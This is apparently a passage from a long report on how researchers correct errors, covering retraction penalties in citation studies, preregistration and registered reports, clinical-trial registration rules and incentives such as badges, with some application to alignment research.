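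The scenarios also involve one admission at a time, while a ledger collects many on one page. A survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in research papers, gives some idea of how reviewers react to repeated errors. Of 94 researchers, only four would reject a paper for a single incorrect citation, and most would mention it in minor comments. If a paper had several incorrect or fake citations, 56 would reject it immediately. The second question covers both carelessness and possible fraud, and neither question involves an author who admits the error. Still, the difference in responses adds to the worry that readers will hold a long ledger against its author.

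### Evidence from AI researchers

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers how often they lose confidence in their own findings, or why they keep quiet about it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed a similar survey for machine learning and said it would be easy to run. It cited a 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. *GhostCite* asks about citations, mostly other people's, so it doesn't answer either question.

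The little evidence about the field's habits comes from people who want to change them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that voluntarily withdrawing an accepted paper is "culturally abnormal" in machine learning, even when the authors acknowledge their mistakes. If so, an AI researcher who withdraws a paper stands out more than a psychologist would, and the psychology experiments may underestimate the risk of admitting error. But forum moderators rewarded candour when they promoted Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, so norms may differ between conferences and the forums where alignment researchers post.

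A survey of alignment researchers would be inexpensive, because Rohrer and colleagues have put their questions and anonymised data online. In the original survey, questionable research practices were the most common cause of lost confidence, at 52%. The new questions would need to cover the AI versions of these practices, such as reporting only the best of several training runs or comparing a new method with a weak baseline. The organisers should send the survey to a full list of staff at particular organisations, so that they know how many people declined to answer. They would have to publish only grouped results, because a job title and a research topic could identify a respondent in a field this small. They should also ask whether an employer had to approve the disclosure.

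## Citations and careers after a retraction

Citation databases record how often other researchers cite an author before and after a retraction. They therefore give partial evidence of what happens to real scientists, which experiments with imaginary ones can't provide. Most of the cases come from biomedicine, and a retraction is harsher than most entries in a ledger of failed claims would be.

### Errors that authors reported themselves

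The most encouraging evidence for honest authors comes from *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013), which examined 1,423 retractions in the Web of Science, a large citation database. In 312 of these (22%), the authors had reported the error to the journal themselves. To isolate the effect of a single retraction, the team excluded authors who had several. This left 667 retracted papers by 1,737 authors, and 45,039 of their earlier papers, all still in good standing.

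The team matched each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year, one cited slightly more before the retraction and one slightly less. In about two-thirds of cases, the pair's average matched the paper's citation history exactly, and the main analysis uses only those cases. If the paper was then cited less than the pair's average, the difference was the estimated effect of the retraction.

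| Change in yearly citations, compared with matched papers | Authors reported the error | Authors did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper, five or more years later | −86.2% | −81.5% |
| Authors' earlier papers, first two years | no significant change | −4.7% |
| Authors' earlier papers, five or more years later | no significant change | −12.5% |

When the authors hadn't reported the error themselves, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations over the whole period. Even papers published ten years before the retraction lost citations. The average loss was only 0.091 citations a year per paper, but the average author had 25.9 earlier papers and so lost 2.36 citations a year across them, compared with 2.88 for the average retracted paper.

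People who report their own errors may differ from people who get caught, and their errors may differ too. Suppose misconduct reduces an author's citations by 11.5% and an honest mistake doesn't reduce them at all, whoever reports it. If 60% of the cases that weren't self-reported are misconduct and none of the self-reported ones are, the first group will lose an average of 6.9% of citations and the second will lose none, even though self-reporting made no difference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported errors may have been more innocuous, and they can't rule this out because they matched papers on citations, not on what had gone wrong.

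It is also unclear what counts as self-reporting an error. In a later study, a team read 1,250 retraction notices and classed 48% of the retractions as author-led, more than double the share in the Web of Science data. The samples cover different years, but a retraction that an author requests after a reader complains could plausibly be classed either way.

Lu's comparison also leaves out errors that nobody ever discovers, and an author deciding whether to admit an error has to consider that it may never be found. An author who admits an error loses an average of 2.88 citations a year, while one who is caught loses another 2.36 on earlier papers, for a total of 5.24. If only citations count, admission is the better choice in the cost model only when the chance of discovery is above 2.88/5.24, or 55%. An author with just three earlier papers would lose only about 0.27 citations a year on them,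 which raises the threshold to 91%. A junior author who considers only citations therefore has very little selfish reason to come forward.

### Misconduct, mistakes and eminence

*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members who had a retraction with others who had none, and found that citations to the first group's earlier papers fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than ordinary ones after fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of a difference after honest mistakes. Readers apparently revise their opinion most when someone they thought highly of turns out to have cheated.

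*Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier estimate of 10% for retractions in general and 20% for those involving misconduct. It also reports that several authors with many retractions ranked among the most cited scientists over their whole careers, but only a minority of them did so in the latest year.

Estimates of the penalty for each cause of retraction depend on retraction notices, which can be vague or tactfully worded. If some notices present fraud as a mistake, the real penalty for honest mistakes is smaller than estimated. A sample of faculty members also provides little evidence about doctoral students.

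In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi, who had earlier measured the retraction penalty, studied which members of a team lose citations after a retraction. The Matthew effect is the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work. They found the opposite pattern for blame after retractions. Eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier papers, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

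Readers could blame a junior author more than a senior one for a failed paper without any malice. Suppose they think a well-known professor has a 5% chance of being careless and an unknown student a 20% chance, and a joint paper fails if either of them is. The chance of failure is 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 24%. Once the paper has failed, readers should put the chance that the student was careless at 0.20/0.24, or 83%, and the chance that the professor was at 21%. If the student had written the paper with another unknown student, the figure for each would be 56%, so the professor's reputation increases suspicion of the student.

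This is compatible with the finding about eminent scientists and fraud, because Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger compared eminent and ordinary scientists across many retractions, while Jin's team compared scientists who shared a retraction. Citation habits may also explain part of the pattern within teams. A famous author's older papers may be standard references that researchers keep citing, whatever they now think of the author.

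Co-authors seem to keep working much as before. *Costly Collaborations* found no observable change in how many authors, institutions or countries appeared on their papers after the retraction. Retractions also affect other people in the same line of research. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) followed papers on topics close to those of over 1,100 retracted articles. These related papers lost 5% to 10% of their citations, and the loss was larger after fraud than after honest mistakes. Colleagues in a small field may therefore have reason to hope that a paper is never retracted or, if it is, that the cause was an honest mistake rather than fraud.

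### Who stops publishing

For *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2023), Memon, Makovi and AlShebli started with 4,578 papers that journals and conferences retracted between 1990 and 2015, and traced their 14,579 authors in a database of about 263 million publications. They excluded mass retractions and authors with more than one retraction. They counted an author as having left publishing in the year of their last publication, or at the start of an unusually long gap.

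The paper's discussion section gives 45.9% as the share of authors who left in the year of the retraction or the year before. The results section shows that this is a share of the 5,225 authors who had left by 2020, so it represents 2,400 people, or about 16% of the whole sample.

The reason for a retraction made some difference, but less than one might expect. Among authors who hadn't left well before the retraction, the study's figures imply that roughly 15% stopped publishing around the time of a retraction for a mistake, compared with roughly 19% for misconduct and 21% for plagiarism, which here includes reusing one's own text.

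Many of these people would have left anyway. Plenty of doctoral students publish a paper or two and then take a job outside research, and those who left had been publishing for an average of 2.5 years, compared with 13.4 for those who stayed. More than a third of the 2,400 published for the last time in the year before the retraction, so the notice can't have caused them to leave, although an investigation might have.

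Memon and colleagues addressed this by matching 2,743 of the authors to people with similar careers and no retraction, who had published in the same year as the retracted paper. The authors with a retraction still left earlier. In a separate statistical model, a retraction made an author about 5.7 times as likely to leave in any given year. That figure is probably too high because the model includes only authors who had a retraction at some point. None of them could have left before publishing the retracted paper, so the model has no departures in those earlier years.

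Publicity seems to matter. About three-quarters of the retracted papers got no online attention in the six months before or after the retraction. Among the rest, the gap between authors with retractions and their matches was wider for papers that got more attention.

Over the five years after a retraction, authors who continued publishing kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than matched authors did, whether the authors or the journal had led the retraction. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive on average, except after retractions for mistakes. Authors who continued publishing may have had the most support or determination, so their experience is a poor guide to what the average author can expect. Makovi and AlShebli disclose that the retraction of one of their own papers inspired the study.

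### Why junior authors may be right to worry

Scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's survey expected more damage to their own reputations than they said they would inflict on others. The citation studies mostly suggest that this fear is exaggerated for established authors who made an honest error. Scientists can also have distinguished careers despite a retraction. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) reports that 3.3% of the scientists most cited over their careers have at least one retraction, though a list of the most cited can't include anyone whose career a retraction ended.

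A retraction is worse for a junior author than for a senior one. The authors who left around the time of a retraction had published 4.8 papers on average, so losing one removed about a fifth of their record. The others had published an average of 69, so one paper was 1.4% of theirs. If the error was in a joint paper, colleagues are likely to suspect the less famous author. Most of the decisions that determine whether someone has a research career also come in the first few years, when a hiring panel has little other work to judge.

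The split by career stage in Memon's data seems to support this, though career length itself explains part of the difference. Among authors who left, about 65% of those within three years of their first paper did so around the time of the retraction, compared with about 10% of those with careers of ten or more years. Someone who published a first paper two years before a retraction can't have left five years before it, so newer authors had fewer years in which they could have left.

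None of these studies measures job offers, grants or promotions. Lu's reassuring result concerns citations to earlier papers. It gives professors a good reason to report an error, but it barely applies to doctoral students, who have few earlier papers. Students also may not get to choose whether to report an error if a senior co-author would rather keep quiet. Respondents in *Opening the black box of article retractions* said that the journal's attitude strongly affected how they felt about the process, and some swore never to ask for a retraction again.

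### Whether readers notice

A retraction lowers citations substantially but doesn't end them. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, counted citations to over 3,000 retracted papers in the five years before and after retraction. The average fell from about five a year to two, while the average for similar unretracted papers rose from four to five. The decline takes time. *Does Science Self-Correct?*, by Clancy, describes an earlier study in which retracted papers received 45% as many citations as comparable papers within a year, and eventually 20%.

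Most people who still cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Some writers will have finished their articles before the retraction notice appeared. Others may have cited the paper in passing, without relying on its results.

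Studies disagree on how often later authors rely on retracted results. In the study that Clancy describes, most later citations of 20 retracted papers either came from authors who seemed aware of the retraction or did not build on the findings. Older research that Lu and colleagues cite found that authors still accepted the original claims in half or more of later citations. The disagreement isn't surprising, because 20 papers is a small sample and deciding whether a sentence builds on a finding takes judgement.

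A reference to a retracted paper can be a useful warning, even if the citation was made before the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covered 10.5 million biomedical papers, of which 2.1% cited work retracted by February 2024, whether the retraction came before or after the citation. Over the next 32 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers with one such reference and 0.035% of those with none. Much of this difference arises because retractions cluster in certain journals and years, but among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still about three times as high for those with at least one such reference. Almost all papers with a retracted reference remain in good standing, so the reference is only a reason to check the paper.

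A failed replication has far less effect on citations than a retraction. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) studied 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other teams had tried to replicate in the large 2015 project. Those that failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited the attempt to replicate it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure to replicate.

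A retraction changes the status of the paper itself, which publishers and databases can display, whereas a failed replication is a separate document that a reader has to find. A ledger entry on an author's own web page would be just as easy to miss.

### The Retraction Watch database

The main tool for finding retractions is the database that Retraction Watch began as a journalism project. In May 2021 it listed 26,504 retracted papers from 5,844 journals and conferences, giving one or more of 104 possible reasons for each. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers called DOIs for most journals, bought the database in 2023 and made it free to use. Several reference managers, which researchers use to store papers and format citations, now check their users' libraries against it. Zotero, for example, marks retracted papers in a user's library and warns anyone who tries to cite one.

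Retraction alerts in reference-management software can reach someone who saved a paper years ago and has no reason to revisit the journal's website and see the retraction notice. The software can only flag papers it can match, usually by DOI or by their number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The alerts can't help people who copy a reference from another paper's bibliography without adding it to their library. No trial appears to have measured how much the alerts reduce citations to retracted work.

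A database of retractions can list only what publishers retract and announce. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor's account, cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had flagged on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. Only 21.5% of them received a correction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main publishers of computing research, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, it also keeps a non-public "dark archive" whose contents outsiders can't verify.

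The database also shows that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, about twice as many as in 2020, and that the publisher Hindawi accounted for more than 8,000 of the 2023 retractions. The career studies cover earlier decades, and the main ones exclude authors with several retractions. If readers now associate retraction with mass fraud, an honest author could face more suspicion than those studies suggest. An individual notice with a clear explanation may also stand out more than it used to.

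### Preprints and forum posts

Much alignment research is outside this system because the database mostly covers journals and conferences. Readers see arXiv's withdrawal banner only if they go back to the paper's page. An author can also fix a serious error by uploading a new version, which leaves no retraction for a database to list. A citation that gives only the title and year doesn't show which version the citing author read.

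Withdrawn claims are even harder to track in forum posts. The posts usually have no DOI, so a reference manager has no identifier to match, and there is no standard way to mark a claim in them as withdrawn. People who know Redwood's injury-classifier project only from a summary don't see the note on its post, and a researcher who cites *Zoom In* may never hear of Cammarata's essay.

Citation databases cover forum posts poorly, so the penalty for withdrawing one has not been measured. A researcher could list withdrawn arXiv papers and corrected posts in AI safety, record who found each fault, and match them with similar work from the same months. The sample would be small, and posts would need a measure other than citations, such as links from later posts. But the sample would include people the biomedical studies miss, many of whom have few earlier papers and work outside universities.

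## What preregistration and registered reports changed

Readers often miss a correction because it comes after the original claim. With preregistration, a researcher puts the claim on public record before anyone knows whether it is true.

### From plan to verdict

The researcher posts the plan on a public site that dates it, follows it as closely as possible and reports any departures in the final paper, as *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) explains. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language.)

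A preregistered plan has to be detailed enough for someone else to judge whether the prediction failed. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected 38 psychology plans and looked for a hypothesis, a list of variables and how the researchers would measure them, a sample size, a procedure and a statistical model. Seven plans lacked at least one of these, and for another four, they could not be sure which document was the final plan.

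Researchers who don't commit to a plan in advance can find something to report in almost any data. Suppose a drug does nothing and a team measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team names a single outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive is 5%. The other 95% of the time, anyone who reads the plan can see that the prediction failed.

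A registered report adds a journal's promise to publish the paper whatever the result. Researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. Reviewers check that the methods are detailed enough to repeat and that the plan includes tests of whether the experiment worked, such as a comparison with a known effect. If they approve, the journal gives what *Registered report guidelines* calls in-principle acceptance, which holds as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the data sensibly.

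Reviewers see the study again when it is finished. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* has them confirm that the hypotheses have not changed since approval, that the authors followed the procedure, and that any unplanned analyses are sound. Authors no longer need a positive result to get published, so they have less reason to hide a failed prediction.

### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

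Registered reports and ordinary papers may differ in other ways. Researchers may choose registered reports for predictions they doubt, because the journal will publish the result even if the prediction fails, and the format may attract unusually careful people. Some registered reports repeat earlier studies, and the positive rate among the rest is about 50%. In ordinary papers, researchers may list supported hypotheses before unsupported ones.

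Riskier hypotheses could explain the low rate of supported predictions in registered reports, but not the 96% rate in ordinary papers. Studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect will miss one in five even when every hypothesis is correct. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and run studies that almost never miss a real effect. Their studies have usually been much weaker than that. Many failed predictions must therefore be missing from ordinary papers, or appear there as successes.

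*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a doctoral thesis, made a closer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible, and counting every hypothesis. On average, registered reports found at least partial support for 46% of their hypotheses, and ordinary papers for 78%. The gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study, though the two studies counted differently. The people who classified the results knew which kind of paper they were reading, which could have influenced them.

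O'Mahony also found that registered reports did not state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary papers. About 69% of hypotheses in registered reports were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in ordinary papers. Registering a vague prediction in advance and having a journal approve it doesn't make it easier to mark as failed.

Preregistration seems to do less when a journal hasn't promised to publish the results. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%, and the difference in effect sizes was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537.

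One likely reason is that a journal can still reject a preregistered study that fails, or its authors may never submit it. But the team counted results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies and nearly every result in the others, so the comparison is weak evidence that preregistration has no effect. Together, the studies suggest that authors report more failures when a journal has already agreed to publish them than when they have only posted a plan.

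### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

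Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos | 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo |
| Companies had less influence on later trials | 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or medicines |
| Researchers were running out of promising drugs | US regulators had already approved the treatments |
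| Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out |
| The NHLBI took a more direct part in running trials | It did so in nearly 80% of the later trials, which may have mattered |

Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a registered main outcome, those researchers could have presented that benefit as the main result. If all 12 had done so, the share of positive trials would have been at least 48%, not far below the earlier 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome.

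The comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the public registry opened, so researchers must have registered them partway through. Late registration can still stop a team from switching outcomes once it sees the results, but it can't have influenced which treatments the teams chose to test or how they designed the trials.

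### Departures from the plan

Claesen and colleagues compared the 27 usable plans with the published studies. All came from papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) each had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding participants in 12.

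Researchers can disclose departures from their plan briefly. One team reported that it had planned to test 80 children but recruited an extra one by mistake. Another reported that it had excluded four people for ignoring the instructions, that the plan did not include this exclusion, and that including them would not have changed the results.

Some departures from preregistered plans remove failed predictions from the record. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 plans with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies, the article left out at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added at least one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Anyone who counted failures from the articles alone would miss any failed hypotheses that were left out.

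Clinical trials have similar problems, as the COMPare team's letters to journals showed. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 earlier studies and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covered trials in journals on digestive and liver disease, and 32 of the 56 trials with a discrepancy had one that favoured a statistically significant result. In 15 of those 32, the researchers had dropped a registered main outcome that was not significant.

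Many departures from a preregistered plan are harmless, and some improve the study. A researcher who discovers that the planned statistical test doesn't suit the data should use a better one. But readers need to know about the change, and most won't open the plan to look for it. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either kept to their plans or disclosed every departure.

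### A retracted paper about rigour

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that new findings from four laboratories had replicated unusually well. The laboratories had used large samples, preregistration and open materials. One of the lead researchers, Brian Nosek, directs the Center for Open Science, which promotes these practices. In *The reforms are working*, the center presented the paper as demonstrating that low replicability "is not inevitable".

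*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after Bak-Coleman and Devezer challenged it and the journal investigated for more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said they had. It also says they misstated what they had designed the study to test, chose outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both incompletely.

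In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also reported being able to find preregistrations for only a handful of its pilot studies. Each finding had come from a pilot, followed by a larger confirmatory study. The paper sometimes measured replication against the pilots and sometimes against the confirmatory studies, so its argument needed the rigorous practices to cover both. Two reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots before publication.

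The critics could establish what had gone wrong because the project's files were public. This openness also puts researchers who register their work at a disadvantage, because critics can't check how a team describes a plan it never posted. One commenter on Jessica's post argued that overstated causal claims and missing preregistration are so common that journals would have to retract huge numbers of papers if they applied the same standard to everyone. Jessica agreed that the paper had received unusual scrutiny but thought the retraction was right, partly because the authors had known about some of the problems for years.

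The editors invited the authors to submit a new paper. A commenter who had helped write the critique called the invitation a show of good faith, not an apology for the retraction.

The retraction doesn't show that the practices fail. It removes a prominent piece of evidence that they raise replication rates.

### What SCORE adds

The 2026 study in which about half of the papers replicated can't fill that gap. It was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and tested papers published from 2009 to 2018. Many of those papers appeared before the reforms or while the reforms were still spreading, and the replication rate showed no statistically significant change by publication year. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and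 behavioural sciences*. In about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result that conflicted with the original pattern.

SCORE also measured how much results depend on the choice of analysis, which preregistration restricts. For each of 100 papers, at least five independent analysts used the same data to answer the same question. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same result as the original. In 74% the analysts reached the same conclusion as the original authors, in 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. An author who can try several defensible analyses before choosing one therefore has considerable room to find a favourable answer. Committing to one analysis in advance removes that room, but the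 planned analysis may still be poor.

Another part of SCORE tested whether researchers could reproduce the published numbers by rerunning the original analysis on the original data. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, the results at least approximately matched the published numbers for 91% of the papers tested, compared with 38% when SCORE's researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

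People were also fairly good at predicting which findings would replicate. Their forecasts, collected by two methods, were right 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. An organisation with many old claims and little time could ask outsiders to forecast which will fail, and check those first.

### Preregistered work on AI models

Machine-learning researchers can also search until something works, because they usually try many hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* compares searching for settings that give the desired result to p-hacking. Suppose two methods are equally good, and luck typically moves each method's score by one point from run to run. If a researcher reports the best of 20 runs for one and a single run for the other, the first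 will appear nearly two points better on average.

Researchers often can't name the right settings in advance, but they can register how they will choose them. They could commit to giving the new method and a competing method the same number of runs, and to not looking at the final test scores until they have chosen the settings. Such a plan would have prevented one of the errors behind the early success of sparse autoencoders as classifiers.

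In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drafted questions for preregistration plans in different kinds of language research and argued for registered reports. By then, major machine-learning conferences had hosted several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. Preregistration remains uncommon in the field, but two papers from 2026 show how it can work with current models.

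*IatroBench* (2026) measures harmful omissions in language models' answers to medical questions. Its researchers registered their hypotheses before the main round of data collection, and the paper lists each registered test beside the one they ran. They had planned to average scores within each scenario and exclude empty answers, but they instead analysed individual answers and counted empty ones from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, as harmful omissions. Under the original plan, whose results the paper also reports, five of the six models exceeded the threshold for harm and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), so readers can see that the conclusion about GPT-5.2 depends on the change.

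*Alignment Backfire* (2026) tests whether safety instructions work in groups of AI agents across 16 languages. The paper labels the first of its four studies exploratory and says the hypotheses came after earlier results. For the second study, the researchers explored first and then registered a plan for the confirmatory stage. They also registered plans for the other two studies, and updated the last plan twice because they had to substitute models.

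Substitutions like these will be common in alignment research because companies withdraw models, sometimes before a study is finished, and a replacement may behave differently. Researchers can reduce the problem by naming a backup model in the plan, or a rule for choosing one. They should also save the original outputs, as *Alignment Backfire* did with its conversation logs, so that others can recheck the analysis after the model is gone.

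Experiments on existing models are cheap, so outsiders can repeat a registered test with new prompts for far less than it costs to recruit hundreds of people. But a researcher can also run the experiment privately in an afternoon, see the result and then register a "prediction". The date on the plan proves only when the researcher posted it. A psychologist could cheat in the same way, but would have to recruit participants first. For important claims, someone else could write the final test questions after the plan is public and run the test. Few outsiders, however, can afford to repeat experiments that require training a large model.

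Much alignment research is exploratory. An interpretability researcher may start with no hypothesis to register, and any plan they wrote would probably be too vague for a result to contradict. Preregistration becomes useful once the researcher thinks they have found something. They can then state what the same method should find in a second model and what result would prove them wrong.

Speed is a greater obstacle for registered reports. The preregistered psychology papers in van den Akker's comparison averaged about eight and a half months from submission to acceptance, and a registered report needs one review before the experiment and another after it. A plan for testing a particular AI model could still be under review when the company replaces the model. Alignment researchers would need reviewers who can judge a short plan within days, or a journal willing to approve a general method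 that authors can apply to whatever models are available.

Researchers could also register predictions about unreleased models. A team that finds a failure in today's models could publish its test code, predict how often the next version will fail, and run the test on release day. Outsiders could not have run the experiment in advance, and the result would be current when it appeared. Staff at the company that built the model might already have seen it fail, so they would need to register their predictions before getting access to it.

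## How correction practices spread or died out

Preregistration became normal in drug trials after leading medical journals refused to publish trials without it. Other attempts to get researchers to disclose more have relied on rewards, such as badges and cash, or on simply asking.

### The journals' deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors from leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials, as *The ICMJE and URM* recounts. From July 1, 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling any patients. Those with trials already under way had until September 13 to register them.

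Registrations in a Japanese registry peaked around the September deadline, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, grew by 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 trials to 22,714, its director Deborah Zarin and her colleagues reported that year. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, writes that drug companies and researchers at first resisted registration, fearing it would be a burden and stifle competition, but that the later response was overwhelming.

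The threat worked because researchers and drug companies badly wanted to publish in these journals, and because an editor could check compliance by looking up one number. Complying was also easy because ClinicalTrials.gov already met the committee's criteria and the committee specified what an entry had to contain. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* lists the requirements, which include the hypothesis, outcomes, target number of participants and funder.

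The rule had much less effect at journals outside the committee. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined 302 reports of randomised trials from November 2010:

| Type of journal | Trial reports | Share giving a registration number |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the committee | 39 | 97% |
| Others that follow the committee's rules | 190 | 50% |
| Journals that don't follow them | 73 | 45% |

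Formally adopting the rule seems to have made little difference. But the 39 reports came from only six journals, which attract large, well-funded trials whose sponsors might have registered them anyway.

After the 2005 deadline, registrations in the Japanese registry fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. Some of this drop was inevitable, since the peak included a backlog of trials already under way. In April 2007 a funder made registration a condition for certain Japanese health research grants, but monthly registrations took more than a year to start rising.

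### A reporting law without fines

Registration shows that a trial exists. A 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. The law effectively came into force for trials due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science website. The site tracks compliance because the government did not do so publicly.

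In 2026 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, reported that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by the law had no results on the site. An independent tracker put the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* by the campaign group TranspariMED. TranspariMED blames such discrepancies on the wording of the law, because the regulator has to check each trial's files to find out whether the law applies.

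Enforcement was rare. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2026 and only eight formal ones. The FDA's table of notices and penalties, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, lists no fine for any of the eight. For each of the six formal notices dated before 2026, it lists a response letter dated three to ten months later, so a formal warning may be enough to get a sponsor's attention.

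Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, another campaign group, petitioned the regulator to do more. The regulator agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On March 30, 2026, it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials, leaving them to check whether each trial was covered instead of checking first itself. TranspariMED had recommended this approach, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expects it to bring out hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, who led the petition, worried that it might be "more symbolic than substantive". The regulator also sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

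Even with no fines, sponsors posted results for 70% to 79% of the trials. Many would have done so without a law, so it's hard to say how much the law achieved. Some of the sponsors who didn't post results weren't hiding anything. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities, where researchers get no career credit for writing up a treatment that didn't work.

### Badges

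In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles whose authors had shared their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 39% in the first half of 2015. Comparison journals without badges hardly changed. Articles with a badge were also more likely to have data that other people could find and use.

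The badge may not have caused this large increase in data sharing, because the journal introduced other reforms at about the same time, and authors who already liked sharing data may have begun to send it their papers. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) avoided both problems with a randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. They divided 160 articles into two groups of 80 and offered a badge to authors in only one group. Authors shared data for two articles in each group.

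Too few articles shared data for the trial to rule out a modest benefit. It does rule out a rise like the one at *Psychological Science*, at least for medical researchers, who often have to protect patients' privacy. A badge may help most where researchers already want to share and need only a little encouragement. A ledger badge would also have the drawback of telling readers that the author has made mistakes.

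### Paying for errors

ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern, offers money instead. It pays experts to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and pays the papers' authors to cooperate. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reported the rates in August 2024:

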